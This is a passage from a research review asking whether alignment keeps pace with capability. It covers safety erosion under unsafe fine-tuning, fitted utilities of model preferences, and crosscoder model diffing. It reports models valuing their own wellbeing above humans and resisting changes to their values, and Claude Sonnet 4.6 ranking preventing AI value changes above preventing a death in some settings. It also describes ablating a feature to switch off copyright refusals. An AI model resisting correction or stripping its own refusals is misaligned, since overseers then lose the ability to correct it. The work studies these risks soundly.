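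The basins for maths, coding and general knowledge widened too, so the wider safety basins don't show that safety keeps pace with capability. The thesis concerns the ratio between the widths, but the plots show only that each one grows. Parameter count is a poor substitute for that ratio. From 7 to 32 billion parameters, a doubling in width corresponds to an exponent of about 0.45. If parameter count measured capability, safety would be falling behind under a rule like Canale's. But if the maths basins widened at the same rate, safety would have kept up exactly.

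There is no comparable trend for the share of safety-critical weights. Wei and colleagues obtained similar results for Llama 2 7B and 13B, two sizes from one generation. In the four models that Dashtbani and Dmitrienko attacked, the harmfulness score before retraining rose steadily with size, from 0.71 at 2 billion parameters to 0.81 at 8 billion. This rise does not establish that safety weakens with scale, because the models come from three developers and the score rewards specific and useful answers, which larger models are better at writing.

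### Do larger models revert more readily?

Chen and colleagues infer from the wider basins that larger models are more robust to fine-tuning. In *Language Models Resist Alignment*, Ji, Wang and colleagues (2024) report fine-tuning experiments that suggest the opposite. They propose that models are elastic, meaning that further training tends to return them to the behaviour they learned in pre-training.

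Ji and colleagues' theory treats a model as a way of compressing its training data, since good predictions allow shorter encodings. Suppose a model is trained on a huge pre-training dataset and a small alignment dataset, then on a little new data. They prove that the model's fit to each older dataset worsens at a rate inversely proportional to that dataset's size. If pre-training used a trillion tokens and alignment used ten million, the fit to the alignment data would worsen about 100,000 times as fast, up to a constant factor. They compare this to two springs joined end to end, where the softer spring stretches more under the same pull.

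This would explain why the thesis might be true, since most skills come from pre-training and most safe behaviour from the much smaller stage that follows. However, the theory is about the amount of data rather than values, so a skill taught with a small dataset would be just as easy to lose as safe behaviour. The proof also assumes a particular statistical distribution for the data and treats the model as having learned all the datasets together, whereas developers train on them in sequence.

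Ji and colleagues tested whether moving a model back towards an earlier stage of fine-tuning is easier than moving it forward. They saved three snapshots during fine-tuning, then trained earlier snapshots on the outputs of later ones, and later snapshots on the outputs of earlier ones. Training backwards had the lower loss in all 27 comparisons, across three models and three datasets, although some differences were tiny (0.1719 against 0.1721 in one case). The gap between the first and last snapshots was larger for Llama 2 13B than for 7B on two of the datasets and smaller on the third, so these results show no clear effect of model size.

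In a different experiment, researchers trained Qwen models with 0.5, 4 and 7 billion parameters on 1,000 to 10,000 examples of safe conversation, and then on 100 to 2,000 unsafe ones. Larger models lost safety faster at first and more slowly afterwards. The researchers found the same pattern with positive and negative film reviews, and when they compared snapshots of a small model, TinyLlama, after 2, 2.5 and 3 trillion tokens of pre-training.

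Ji and colleagues read the steep initial drop as the model springing back to its pre-training behaviour. But larger models may learn faster from any data, including unsafe data. To separate the two explanations, researchers could train each model on a behaviour that neither pre-training nor safety training had taught it. If larger models learned that behaviour faster by the same margin, their quicker loss of safety would be evidence only of faster learning. The results from three sizes in one family should not be treated as a scaling law, since Ji and colleagues leave a quantitative test of whether elasticity grows with parameter count to future work.

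The choice of fine-tuning data complicates such a test. *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* (2026), which builds on the elasticity theory, finds that examples trigger the most reversion when the aligned model's predictions differ sharply from the training target. For a given example, this gap may be smaller in a large model than in a small one, so the same dataset can cause different amounts of reversion at each size.

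The disagreement about larger models may also be less direct than it seems. Basin width describes random movement, and most random directions have little to do with safety. Fine-tuning on unsafe data moves the weights in a direction chosen to change the model's behaviour. Chen and colleagues expect larger models to need smaller movements to learn new data. Smaller movements would help a harmless update stay inside the basin, but a harmful update might also need less movement. Researchers could fine-tune every size in one model family on unsafe answers and, separately, on wrong arithmetic, and record how far the weights move before each behaviour fails. The results would show whether safety becomes easier to disrupt than skill as models grow.

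## Testing whether value-related representations grow stronger with scale

More capable language models choose more consistently when researchers ask which of two outcomes they prefer, and probes predict those preferences more accurately from the models' activations. *Utility Engineering* (Mazeika, Yin and colleagues, 2025) concluded that value systems emerge in models as they scale up. But studies from 2026 found that the preferences are less orderly than they first appeared, shift with the task a model is doing, and have little effect on how well it performs. Finding that a value is easier to read in a larger model is therefore weak evidence that alignment keeps pace with capability.

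### What "stronger" could mean

A value is **readable** if a probe can recover it from the activations. Researchers measure this by the probe's accuracy on examples it was not trained on. *Interpreting and Steering LLM Agents for Social Simulations* (2026) describes a typical procedure. Researchers record the activation h at the last token of each prompt, rescale its entries, and fit a classifier with the score w · h + b, where w is a list of weights and b is a constant. They train a probe at each of several layers and keep the one that performs best on held-out data. The study's probe classified 82% of held-out preference choices correctly.

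Reporting a probe's accuracy only at its best layer slightly overstates that accuracy. This bias may grow with model size, because larger models usually have more layers to choose from. Their activations are also wider, which gives a linear probe more dimensions to fit. A rise in accuracy is better evidence that value-related representations have strengthened if a probe for something unrelated to values improves less.

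A larger model may also represent a value in **finer detail**. For example, a small model might have a single feature that responds to anything unfair, while a larger one has separate features for unequal pay, biased judges and cheating at games. Researchers could train a sparse autoencoder on each model and count the features that respond to unfairness. They would also check how specific each feature is, for instance by measuring what share of the texts that activate the unequal-pay feature are about unequal pay. An autoencoder with a bigger dictionary can split one concept into more features, so the count means little unless the dictionaries are comparable.

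**Causal centrality** is how much behaviour changes when researchers alter a representation by steering or ablation. For example, a model might have a two-number activation that is (3, 3) for outcomes it likes and (−3, −3) for outcomes it dislikes, but its next layer might use only the first number. A probe could then read the preference perfectly from the second number, even though steering that number would not change the model's behaviour.

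*Low-Resource Preference Adaptation of LLMs via Activation-Based Label Propagation* (2026) finds that pretrained models encode preference information before any alignment training, and uses probes to read it and label data for later fine-tuning. Optimists and pessimists about alignment both accept this finding, so it doesn't favor either side.

### Turning choices into utilities

Mazeika and colleagues wrote 500 short descriptions of outcomes, such as receiving a kayak, becoming a fry cook, or a 10% fall in global poverty. They showed models pairs of these outcomes and asked which they would prefer, allowing only "A" or "B" as answers. They usually asked each question ten times and presented the options in both orders.

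They then fitted a Thurstonian model, which treats the utility of each outcome as a random draw from a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ². The probability of choosing x over y is

P(x over y) = Φ((μₓ − μᵧ) / √(σₓ² + σᵧ²))

where Φ is, as before, the share of a standard bell curve below a value. Suppose the fall in poverty has a mean utility of 1, the kayak has a mean of 0, and both have a variance of 0.5. The difference in means is 1 and the square root is also 1, so the formula predicts that the model chooses the fall in poverty Φ(1), or 84%, of the time.

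With only two outcomes, some pair of utilities will fit any percentage, so a good fit is not evidence of coherence. Adding a third outcome makes the fit testable. If the model also prefers the kayak to the fry-cook job 84% of the time, and the job has the same variance, the job's mean utility must be −1. The formula then predicts that the model prefers the fall in poverty to the job Φ(2), or 98%, of the time. If it chose the job half the time, these utilities would fit its preferences poorly. Coherence, in this sense, means that one set of utilities accounts for nearly all the choices.

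### The rise with capability

Mazeika and colleagues applied this method to 18 open and 5 proprietary models, mostly from 2023 and 2024, and used MMLU exam scores to measure scale. The fitted utilities predicted held-out choices more accurately in higher-scoring models. Preference cycles, where a model prefers x to y, y to z and z to x, fell below 1% in the largest models. A model choosing at random between each pair would produce a cycle in 25% of triples.

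Other signs of ordered preferences also increased with scale. In larger models, the utility of a gamble, such as a 50% chance of $100, was closer to the average utility of its possible outcomes. When asked open questions, such as which painting to save from a museum fire, the largest models named their highest-utility option more than 60% of the time.

Mazeika and colleagues trained linear probes to predict an outcome's utility and variance from a model's activations when it was given that outcome alone. The probes were more accurate on larger models, approaching the accuracy of utilities fitted directly to the models' choices. This shows that preferences are easier to read from the activations of larger models. But the researchers did not steer or ablate the directions they found, so the probes don't show whether models use those directions to choose.

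The rise in fit also depends on how the study treats order effects. Smaller models often chose the same letter, "A" or "B", regardless of which outcome it stood for. Mazeika and colleagues count this as indifference and average over both orders, which greatly improves the fit. Their reading is plausible, but a small model may instead choose "A" because it handles the question format badly. Part of the rise in fit could then reflect a growing ability to answer multiple-choice questions.

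### Changing an option by degrees

Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026), in *Incoherent Values?*, object that researchers can fit a utility function to almost any fixed set of choices, and they test whether a model's preferences extend to new cases. If a model prefers A to B, it should still prefer A after A gets better.

The researchers took outcomes from the earlier study and wrote a ladder of seven versions of each, from worst to best, with the original in the middle. For a recession, the versions might run from a deep slump to a brief dip. After checking the ladders with another language model, the researchers kept 100. They compared every version with 30 fixed statements, 20 times each, and recorded how often the model chose the version. A ladder passes their main test, **strict monotonicity**, if this win rate never falls as the versions improve. Win rates of 0.10, 0.20, 0.35, 0.50, 0.65,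 0.75 and 0.90 pass, but they would fail if the fifth were 0.48, which is lower than the fourth.

The study covers 10 models in 16 configurations, because several models ran both with and without reasoning. On average, 59.5% of the curves passed (one of its charts gives 58.1%), with a range of 10.1% to 80.1%. The models did understand the ladders, since they chose the better of two rungs 97% of the time when comparing them directly. When they compared rungs with other statements, their choices usually trended in the right direction too, but with reversals.

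Strict monotonicity did not rise with size in the GPT-5.4 family:

| Version of GPT-5.4 | Without reasoning | With reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Nano | 25.3% | 58.2% |
| Mini | 54.1% | 74.3% |
| Standard | 41.3% | 58.6% |

Mini beat the larger standard model in both modes, and Nano with reasoning beat the standard model without it. Llama 3.1 8B, a much older and smaller model, scored 60.0%.

These monotonicity scores need careful interpretation because a completely flat curve also passes the test. A model that chose the comparison statement at every rung would score 100%. Claude Opus 4.6 with reasoning had the highest score, but its average curve was fairly flat, and only 58.0% of its comparisons showed a significant trend across the rungs, the lowest figure in the study. GPT-5.4 Nano without reasoning had one of the lowest scores, yet 86.1% of its comparisons showed such a trend. The test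 therefore partly favors models whose choices don't change across the rungs. Within the GPT-5.4 family, though, the share of comparisons with a significant trend doesn't rise with model size either.

The differences between topics are also uncertain. Reasoning models passed 89% of the curves about life and species but only 39% of those about personal freedom. Ajayi and colleagues suggest that models reproduce the disagreements in their training data, but the comparison is based on only four ladders for the first topic and three for the second.

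### How distillation muddies claims about scale

Small models today are often trained partly on the outputs of larger ones and inherit some of their habits, so comparing the two doesn't isolate the effect of size. Even if coherence rises with scale among models trained from scratch, distilling a small model from a large one may shrink or eliminate the gap. The small model might even come out more consistent if its training examples contain mostly the large model's typical answers and few of its odd ones. Ajayi and colleagues conjecture that distillation itself may make a small model more coherent, though they did not test this.

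Distillation could also exaggerate a trend. If only the largest models in a comparison learned from a highly coherent teacher, their better scores would look like an effect of scale.

The two studies also measure scale differently. Mazeika and colleagues plot coherence against a capability score across many model families, while Ajayi and colleagues mainly compare sizes within one recent family. Both results could be correct if coherence improved with better training rather than with more parameters. A fairer test would use several model sizes trained on the same data without distillation. Failing that, one could plot only the seven sizes of Qwen 2.5 in *Utility Engineering*, from 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, which would at least remove the differences between developers.

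### The same choice in another setting

Researchers can test how well a model's values carry over by checking whether its preferences stay the same when the task changes. In *LLMs Contain Multitudes*, Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026) asked five models, ranging from Llama 3.1 8B to Claude Sonnet 4.6, to make the same choices in five settings: a bare question, a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay and a video blog script. The researchers fitted a separate set of utilities for each setting.

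The broad order of 50 outcomes hardly changed, with an average rank correlation of 0.96 between settings. But on average across the models, 60.8% of outcomes changed rank significantly between at least two settings. For the median pair of outcomes, their relative value, computed as the ratio of their utilities, was 2.47 times as large in one setting as in another. These ratios are very sensitive to small changes when one utility is close to zero, so the median is more informative than the extremes, which were far larger.

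Claude Sonnet 4.6 was the most sensitive to the setting, with its median ratio shifting by a factor of 3.68, and Llama 3.1 8B was the least, at 1.69. If this pattern held in more models, preferences would become more coherent within one setting but less stable across settings as capability grew, which is closer to what the thesis predicts. But a capable model may just be better at working out what the reader of a Reddit post expects. Trhlik and colleagues did not separate a change in the model's preferences from a change in its guess about the audience, and five models from several developers cannot establish a trend.

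These results also bear on whether values become more detailed with scale. A larger model may distinguish between more outcomes, but if the fine distinctions depend on whether it is writing an essay or a Reddit post, they would not reliably predict how it will act elsewhere.

### From preference to behaviour

A well-designed test of a value representation would check whether it is causally central as well as readable. *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models* (2026) sets out such a test for Gemma 3 27B and Qwen 3.5 122B. It fits utilities to the models' choices between tasks, such as maths or fiction writing, and trains a probe to predict them from the activations at the end of each task prompt. It then asks three things of the resulting direction:

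- Does it predict the model's preferences on new tasks and in new contexts?
- Does the reading change when the model's evaluation of the same task changes, for example when it adopts an evil persona?
- Does steering along the direction change what the model chooses?

The study also compares the probe with a baseline that sees only the text of the task. Otherwise, the probe might succeed by recognizing the topic, since a model that likes maths problems will have high utilities for prompts that contain equations. Researchers could apply the same checks to other value-related directions, such as truthfulness or sycophancy. To learn about scale, they would run the checks on models of several sizes from one family and track the effect of steering separately from the probe's accuracy.

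Even a direction that controls a model's choices might have little influence on anything else. Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, tested this using only model behavior. They fitted utilities for seven models, including GPT-5.4 mini and DeepSeek V3.2, that predicted held-out choices with 94.4% accuracy on average. They then asked the models to write essays, grant abstracts and technical incident reports, and to translate from Chinese. Each prompt described a competition whose sponsor would fund a particular outcome if the model's entry won. The model ranked that outcome high in one version of the prompt and low in the other.

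A panel of language models judged the entries without knowing which outcome had been promised for each. Entries written for a preferred outcome won 51.2% of the decided comparisons, with a confidence interval of 48.7% to 53.6%. None of the 28 combinations of model and task showed a reliable benefit. Entries written after an explicit appeal for effort won 76.8% of comparisons, with improvements in 25 of the 28 combinations, so the models were able to write better.

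Entries promised to a harmful cause won only 40.5% of the time against entries with no stated cause, so plainly harmful consequences did affect the models' work. Because Zhou and Ackerman chose causes that developers had probably trained the models to avoid, safety training may have influenced effort more than the detailed rankings did. The experiment is narrow, however. A model may not treat a hypothetical sponsor as real, and preferences that don't affect the quality of an essay might still affect the advice a model gives.

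### What preference training moves

The studies so far compare models after training. In *MENTIS*, Saha, Raina and colleagues (2026) compared instruction-following versions of OLMo 2 7B, Mistral 7B, Llama 3.1 8B and Tülu 3 8B before and after further training on people's preferences between answers.

Their main quantity, T1, measures how activations turn from one layer to the next. For each pair of neighbouring layers, they build a square table M in which each entry shows how strongly one number in the first layer's activations varies with one number in the next layer's. They then compute

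S = (M − Mᵀ) / 2

where Mᵀ is M with its rows and columns swapped. T1 is the square root of the sum of the squared entries of S. If M has rows (2, 3) and (1, 2), S has rows (0, 1) and (−1, 0), and T1 is √2, or about 1.41. If M is the same after the swap, T1 is zero. Saha and colleagues interpret what remains as rotation.

Preference training changed T1 by an average of 1.74 for normative concepts, such as justice, and 1.47 for factual ones, which is consistent with training that acts more on values than on facts. But the concept that shifted most was war, which the benchmark labels as factual. Saha and colleagues suggest that the measure tracks whether a concept matters for alignment, not how it is labeled. This is possible, but hard to check because they proposed it after seeing the result.

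In all four pairs, the shifts were also larger on safe prompts than on unsafe ones. In OLMo 2, they averaged 0.0059 for safe prompts and 0.0042 for unsafe ones, on a scale where the untouched model scores just under 1. Preference training therefore seems to change more than refusal, but the changes are very small, less than 1% of the starting value. Such small shifts fit the finding that OLMo 3's representation of moral content had already settled by the end of pretraining.

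*MENTIS* provides no evidence about scale because its four model pairs are all about the same size, by design. Its T1 measure records how much a representation moved but not whether the value became stronger, so a value that weakened could produce the same shift. Saha and colleagues describe their results as correlations, since they did not alter the layers they identified to see whether behaviour changed. Repeating the study on several sizes of one model family would show whether the gap between normative and factual concepts grows with scale. Steering at the layer where the shift peaks, which ranges from about 14 in Mistral to about 30 in Tülu 3, would show whether the shift affects behaviour.

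### Coherent values can be bad values

If larger models did turn out to have coherent values that drive their behavior, the benefit would depend on what those values were. Ajayi and colleagues argue that trusting an autonomous system requires its values to be both coherent and reasonable. An incoherent system is hard to predict, but one with coherent, wrong values is worse because it would apply them reliably in new situations. Coherence alone therefore cannot count against the thesis.

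Some of the preferences Mazeika and colleagues found were clearly undesirable. To compare the value of lives in different countries, they fitted the utility of saving N lives as

U(N) = a × ln(N) + b

with a separate a and b for each country. If two countries have the same a but their values of b differ by 2.3 × a, one life in the first is worth ten in the second, because ln(10) is about 2.3. By this method, GPT-4o would trade roughly ten lives in the United States for one in Japan. It also valued its own wellbeing above that of a middle-class American. The model may deny such preferences if someone asks directly.

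The logarithm makes these rates sensitive to small errors, since increasing the difference in b by 0.7 × a would double the rate. Human life and self-preservation were also among the least stable topics when Trhlik and colleagues changed the setting. Claude Sonnet 4.6 ranked preventing changes to an AI's values above preventing a death in six of seven world regions when writing a school essay, in two when writing a video script, and in none in the other settings. A single exchange rate is thus a poor summary of what a model values, although it is still worrying that even one ordinary setting produces such a ranking.

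The trends with scale are mixed. More capable models were less willing to accept future changes to their values. Mazeika and colleagues measured this by describing futures in which a model's preference between two outcomes had reversed, and checking whether the model disliked larger reversals more. The result resembles Soares's prediction that competence will erode a system's willingness to let people correct it, but it concerns stated preferences, and the study found no evidence that current models actively resist correction. However, more capable models were also generally more averse to gaining power by coercion, which is what optimists would hope to see.

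Larger models' utilities also became more similar, even across developers. Mazeika and colleagues suspect that overlapping pretraining data is the cause. If so, some of the values that grow more coherent with scale come from text that nobody selected for its values, rather than from the training meant to instil good values.

Researchers need a fixed reference to tell whether the content of a model's values improves. *Utility Engineering* offers one possibility, a simulated citizens' assembly whose members vote on the same pairs of outcomes as the model. Llama 3.1 8B agreed with the assembly's majority on 73.2% of held-out questions, and on 90.6% after fine-tuning on the assembly's votes. Running this comparison on every model in a family would show whether agreement rises or falls with size. But Llama 3.3 70B played all six citizens polled per question, so the percentages partly measure how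 closely one Llama model agrees with another. A panel of real people would make a better reference.

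## Comparing two models' internals to find what changed

Counting refusal directions or fitting utilities requires a researcher to decide beforehand what to look for. Model diffing searches for any differences between two models' internals, much as a programmer reviews the lines that changed between two versions of a program, so it might reveal a change that nobody thought to test for. The comparison is fairly easy when one model is a lightly retrained copy of the other, but much harder when the two have different architectures, as successive generations often do.

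### A model and its fine-tuned copy

Since a fine-tuned model has the same shape as the original, researchers can run the same text through both and subtract one set of activations from the other. The thousands of resulting numbers have no obvious meaning, so researchers usually translate them into features. *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning* (2026) does this with a ready-made sparse autoencoder for Gemma 3 1B. It fine-tunes the model on four tasks but leaves the autoencoder unchanged, so any shift in the features must come from the model. However, a fixed autoencoder has no feature for a concept that fine-tuning introduced. At best, such a change would appear as odd activity in other features or as a poorer reconstruction of the activations.

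OpenAI researchers used features to study emergent misalignment, in which a model fine-tuned on a narrow kind of bad example, such as inaccurate health advice, starts to behave badly in unrelated conversations. *Debugging misaligned completions with sparse-autoencoder latent attribution* (Dupre la Tour and Mossing, 2025) describes this earlier work. The researchers first picked the features whose activations changed most after fine-tuning. They then steered with each of these features and had a language model grade the responses, to see which features caused the misaligned behaviour. They needed the shortlist because OpenAI's dictionaries typically have about two million features, and steering with every one would take too much compute.

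The shortlist is the method's weak point because the features that change most don't necessarily cause the behaviour. For example, fine-tuning on health advice presumably makes medical features much more active, whether or not they are related to misalignment.

Dupre la Tour and Mossing therefore estimate how much each feature contributed to a particular response. For a feature with direction d and a prompt token with activation a,

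attribution = −(g · d) × ((a − ā) · d)

Here ā is the average activation over many prompts, and g is the gradient of the loss. The loss is low when the model assigns the response a high probability. Suppose the token's reading along d is 6, the average reading is 2, and the loss falls by 0.5 for each unit the reading rises. The attribution is −(−0.5) × (6 − 2) = 2, so returning the reading to its average would raise the loss by about 2. The feature therefore made the response more likely. The estimate assumes that the loss changes at a constant rate between readings of 2 and 6, and it can be badly wrong where the loss flattens out.

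The researchers repeat the calculation for an acceptable response to the same prompt and subtract. If the attribution for that response is 1.8, the difference is only 0.2, and the feature probably reflects the topic rather than the misbehaviour.

They tested this on a model trained to give inaccurate health information, using 35 pairs of responses, and on a model that sometimes endorsed users' beliefs when it should not have, using 148 pairs. In both cases, they compared two sets of 100 features, those with the largest attribution difference and those whose activations differed most from a separate, aligned model's. More of the attribution features changed behaviour when steered, and their average effect was larger. The same feature ranked first in both cases. It responds to emotionally charged political argument, and steering with it increased misalignment by 53% and undesirable endorsement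 by 40%.

Attribution, however, examines only one model and requires examples of the bad behaviour, so it is better suited to explaining a known failure than to finding an unknown one. To find unknown changes, researchers still need some way to compare models, but Dupre la Tour and Mossing expect activation differences to reveal even fewer of the relevant features after broader fine-tuning, when a model learns many behaviours at once.

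### Why narrow fine-tuning is easy to read

*Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (Minder, Dumas et al., 2025) showed that a simple diff can work well on a narrowly fine-tuned model. Its method, the Activation Difference Lens, runs 10,000 passages of web text through the original and fine-tuned models and averages the difference in their middle-layer activations at each of the first five token positions. To interpret an average difference, the researchers insert it into a prompt that asks the model to repeat tokens and look at which tokens the model predicts. They also steer the fine-tuned model with it and read the text the model produces.

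Even on web text unrelated to its fine-tuning, a model trained on false facts about baking cakes produced tokens such as "Culinary". When the researchers steered it and asked for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist, it began describing a method for baking cakes.

Minder and colleagues tested the lens on 33 fine-tuned models of 1 to 32 billion parameters. They gave the results to an agent built on GPT-5 and asked it to work out the purpose of the fine-tuning. The agent could also ask both the original and the fine-tuned model five questions. It identified the broad purpose for 91% of the models, compared with 39% for an agent that had 50 questions but no lens.

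They attribute this to overfitting. When every training document is about the same subject, a model can lower its loss by favoring that subject in every context. To test this explanation, they took the component of the fine-tuned model's activations along the average difference and replaced it with the original model's. Predictions on the fine-tuning data became worse in all three models tested. Predictions on ordinary text improved in two models, while in Gemma 3 1B the effect was about the same as for control replacements.

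If overfitting causes the trace, more varied training data should weaken it. Minder and colleagues mixed ordinary web text into 40,000 documents containing false facts. One ordinary passage for every ten documents weakened the trace substantially. With equal amounts, no agent averaged more than 2 out of 5, roughly the score for naming the right topic. Part of the trace disappeared because the models also learned the false facts less well. This loss was especially large in Llama 3.2 1B and considerably smaller in Qwen 3 1.7B and Gemma 3 1B.

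Ordinary chat training left little or no trace in the three models that Minder and colleagues examined. One apparent exception, in Qwen 3 1.7B, came from seven Chinese tokens at a single position.

A realistically trained model is much closer to the diluted models than to the cake-baking one, because developers train it on many kinds of data. Success on narrow test models is therefore a poor guide to how well a diff would work on a new release. A diff that finds nothing is also weak evidence that nothing changed, since some of the diluted models kept much of what they had learned after the trace had faded. A small, uniform batch of late training data could also dominate a diff and hide broader changes. When the researchers compared a narrowly fine-tuned chat model with its base model, the agent identified the narrow objective about as well as before, even though the difference now also included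 all of the chat training.

Later work tries to address this problem. *How to train your model organism* (2026) uses the lens to check the quality of test models, and treats a high share of revealing tokens as a sign that a model is unrealistically easy to read. *Diff Mining* (2026) compares the scores that two models give to possible next tokens, and reports finding hidden training objectives in harder cases where earlier methods failed.

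Researchers may be able to find some differences without looking inside the models. *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing* (2026) collects both models' answers to 1,000 prompts from real conversations and has another language model describe how they differ. Researchers can use these descriptions to check whether an internal diff has found anything new. This method cannot replace the internal diff in a test of the thesis, because both sides expect current models to give good answers in most tests.

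### A shared dictionary for two architectures

Subtracting one model's activations from another's doesn't work when the models have different architectures. Activations in OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b have 2,880 entries, while those in an 8-billion-parameter DeepSeek model have 4,096. Even if the lengths matched, the twelfth entry in one model would have no particular relation to the twelfth entry in the other. The models also split text differently, so "1989" may be one token in one model and "198" followed by "9" in the other.

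Jiralerspong and Bricken (2026), in *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*, deal with the last problem by matching stretches of text and taking each model's activation at the final token of the stretch. This worked for more than 99% of the texts they sampled. They then train a **crosscoder**, a sparse autoencoder that serves two models at once. For each matched token, it works as follows:

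- A separate encoder for each model turns the activation into a score for every feature in a shared dictionary.
- The crosscoder averages the two scores for each feature and keeps only the strongest, about 200 per token.
- A separate decoder for each model rebuilds that model's activation from the features that remain.

Every feature therefore has two decoder vectors, one in each model's activation space. If a feature matters only to model A, its vector in model B should be very short. The **relative decoder norm** expresses this as a number between 0 and 1:

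R = length in A / (length in A + length in B)

Suppose each activation is two numbers in model A and three in model B. A feature with vectors (3, 4) in A and (1, 2, 2) in B has lengths of 5 and 3, so R, the length in A divided by the sum of both lengths, is 5/8, or about 0.63. A second feature with the same vector in A but (0.1, 0.2, 0.2) in B has a length of only 0.3 in B, so its R is 5/5.3, or about 0.94. In their toy test, Jiralerspong and Bricken count a feature as exclusive to A if R is above 0.8, exclusive to B if it is below 0.2, and shared if it is in between. The first feature would be shared and the second exclusive to A.

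Standard crosscoders are biased towards shared features because training minimizes the combined error for both models while limiting how many features can be active. For example, a dictionary might have room for one more feature. A shared concept would cut the error by 3 in each model, for a total of 6, and a concept found only in model A would cut it by 4. Training would favor the shared concept, even though the other reduces A's error more.

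In a comparison of Llama 3.1 8B with Qwen 3 8B, even the 500 features most weighted towards Llama had an average R of only 0.888. A feature with that R still has a vector in Qwen about an eighth as long as its vector in Llama.

The decoder norm can also make a shared feature look specific to one side. *ChronoLens* (2026), which uses crosscoders to study how languages change, warns that this can happen when a common training penalty shrinks the feature unevenly. Jiralerspong and Bricken avoid that penalty by keeping only a fixed number of the strongest activations in each batch.

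### Reserving features for each model

The Dedicated Feature Crosscoder divides its dictionary before training. In the main version, 5% of the 131,072 features belong only to model A, 5% only to model B, and 90% to both. The decoder vectors of the A-only features are fixed at zero in B, so errors in reconstructing B's activations don't push those features to become shared.

The true differences between real models are unknown, so Jiralerspong and Bricken first tested the design on artificial data. They created 2,048 concepts as random directions and made 51 exclusive to each of two imaginary models. To imitate a different architecture, they passed the second model's directions through a random transformation. The new design recovered more of the exclusive concepts than a standard crosscoder, especially when the dictionary was smaller than the number of concepts, as it probably is for real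 models. But it generally produced more false positives. Some of its supposedly exclusive features matched shared concepts, and others matched no concept.

Jiralerspong and Bricken accept the extra false positives because an auditor can check a spurious feature and discard it, but cannot check one that never appeared. That is reasonable when searching for dangerous behaviour, but less suited to measuring how much two models differ, since false positives would inflate the count of differences. That count means little anyway, because the researchers decide in advance how many features to reserve.

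A crosscoder can reveal differences only if its shared features correspond across the two models. To test this, Jiralerspong and Bricken took Llama's persona vectors for sycophancy, evil and hallucination, which other researchers' methods can find without a crosscoder. For each vector, they found the ten shared features most similar to it in Llama and averaged the same features' vectors in Qwen, giving more weight to the closest matches. Steering Qwen with the resulting sycophancy vector produced flattery much like Llama's. With the hallucination vector, both models invented Nobel Prize winners. The evidence consists of sample responses, but it supports the match between the two models' features. The same kind of transfer might help researchers compare scores between models.

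### Checking whether a difference is real

To test whether a feature is exclusive to one model, Jiralerspong and Bricken train a separate linear map from that model's activations to the other's, without using the crosscoder. They use the map to translate the feature, steer each model with its own version, and ask a language model to rate the similarity of the effects from 1 to 5. The **exclusivity score** is 6 minus that rating, so 5 means the effect did not transfer. Features from the reserved sections scored 5 more often than the most lopsided features of a standard crosscoder, many of which scored 1.

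In one of the paper's examples, a Llama feature for floating islands made Llama write about island resorts, but its translation made Qwen repeat phrases about "the user". The feature received a high score of 5, although Qwen presumably has a concept of floating islands. A high score means that a linear map failed to translate the direction, which can happen because the other model represents the concept differently or because the map is poor.

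The most informative features concern politics. Qwen refused a question about Tiananmen Square, but adding one of its exclusive features produced text in line with the Chinese Communist Party's account, and subtracting it produced a more truthful answer. A Llama feature for American exceptionalism turned a balanced answer into a claim of American superiority. Across 30 prompts, steering these features had strong effects in their own model and almost none in the other. The researchers also trained crosscoders with smaller reserved shares and repeated the 5% version from different random starting points:

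| Feature | Standard crosscoder | 1% reserved | 3% reserved | 5% reserved (three runs) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Communist Party alignment (Qwen) | Found | Found | Found | 3 of 3 |
| Hong Kong's status (Qwen) | Not found | Not found | Not found | 2 of 3 |
| Taiwan's status (Qwen) | Not found | Not found | Not found | 2 of 3 |
| Chinese lending to poorer countries (Qwen) | Not found | Not found | Found | 2 of 3 |
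| American exceptionalism (Llama) | Not found | Found | Found | 2 of 3 |

Only the broadest feature appeared in every run, so a feature's absence from a single run is weak evidence that the models do not differ in that respect.

Jiralerspong and Bricken expected the political features because of earlier research. When they compared gpt-oss-20b with the DeepSeek model, they also found a feature they had not expected, which controls refusals over copyright. Subtracting it from gpt-oss-20b's activations stopped the refusals, although the model then mostly made up the requested text instead of reciting it. Adding it made the model refuse, on copyright grounds, to give a recipe for a peanut butter and jelly sandwich. This is the study's best evidence that diffing can find a safety-related behaviour nobody was looking for.

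### From a list of differences to a claim about depth

The copyright feature also illustrates a limit of model diffing. The crosscoder revealed a refusal mechanism in gpt-oss-20b with no direct counterpart in the DeepSeek model, but it did not show whether that mechanism is hard to remove or works on unfamiliar requests. Researchers needed a separate steering experiment to learn that one feature could switch it off.

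Jiralerspong and Bricken acknowledge that most of the exclusive features did not correspond to any meaningful difference in behaviour. They also stress that a model can lack another model's representation of a concept and still have the concept, so Llama may understand Communist Party alignment well. A diff also does not show whether a difference came from deliberate training or from an accident of the data.

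A diff can also miss changes. The Llama and Qwen crosscoders explained about 82% of the variance in the activations, so a small change in safe behaviour could be in the unexplained remainder. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, raises the same concern about whether sparse features faithfully describe what a model computes.

Alignment is also hard to follow over several generations because each new crosscoder learns its own dictionary of features. Feature 500 in a comparison of the first and second generations is unrelated to feature 500 in a comparison of the second and third. For snapshots of one model during training, the review describes SAE-Track, which starts each autoencoder from the previous one so that the features stay matched. Anthropic has applied diffing to snapshots of Claude. For separate models, *Reference Feature Atlases for Mechanistic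 Auditing of Language Models* (2026) proposes that researchers reuse a fixed panel of reference features and report anything outside it separately.

Even perfectly matched features would not show whether alignment has kept pace with capability. *Mechanistic Analysis of Alignment Algorithms in Language Models* (2026) notes that alignment training may preserve, strengthen, weaken or redirect a feature of the base model. If a refusal feature became twice as strong from one generation to the next, the new model might refuse more firmly, or it might just have larger activations in general. The thesis predicts that new skills appear without links to the features behind refusal. To test this, researchers could use a diff to identify features for new skills, give the model harmful requests that need those skills, and check whether the old refusal features respond and whether ablating them ends the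 refusals.

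## What developers' internal measurements show from one model generation to the next

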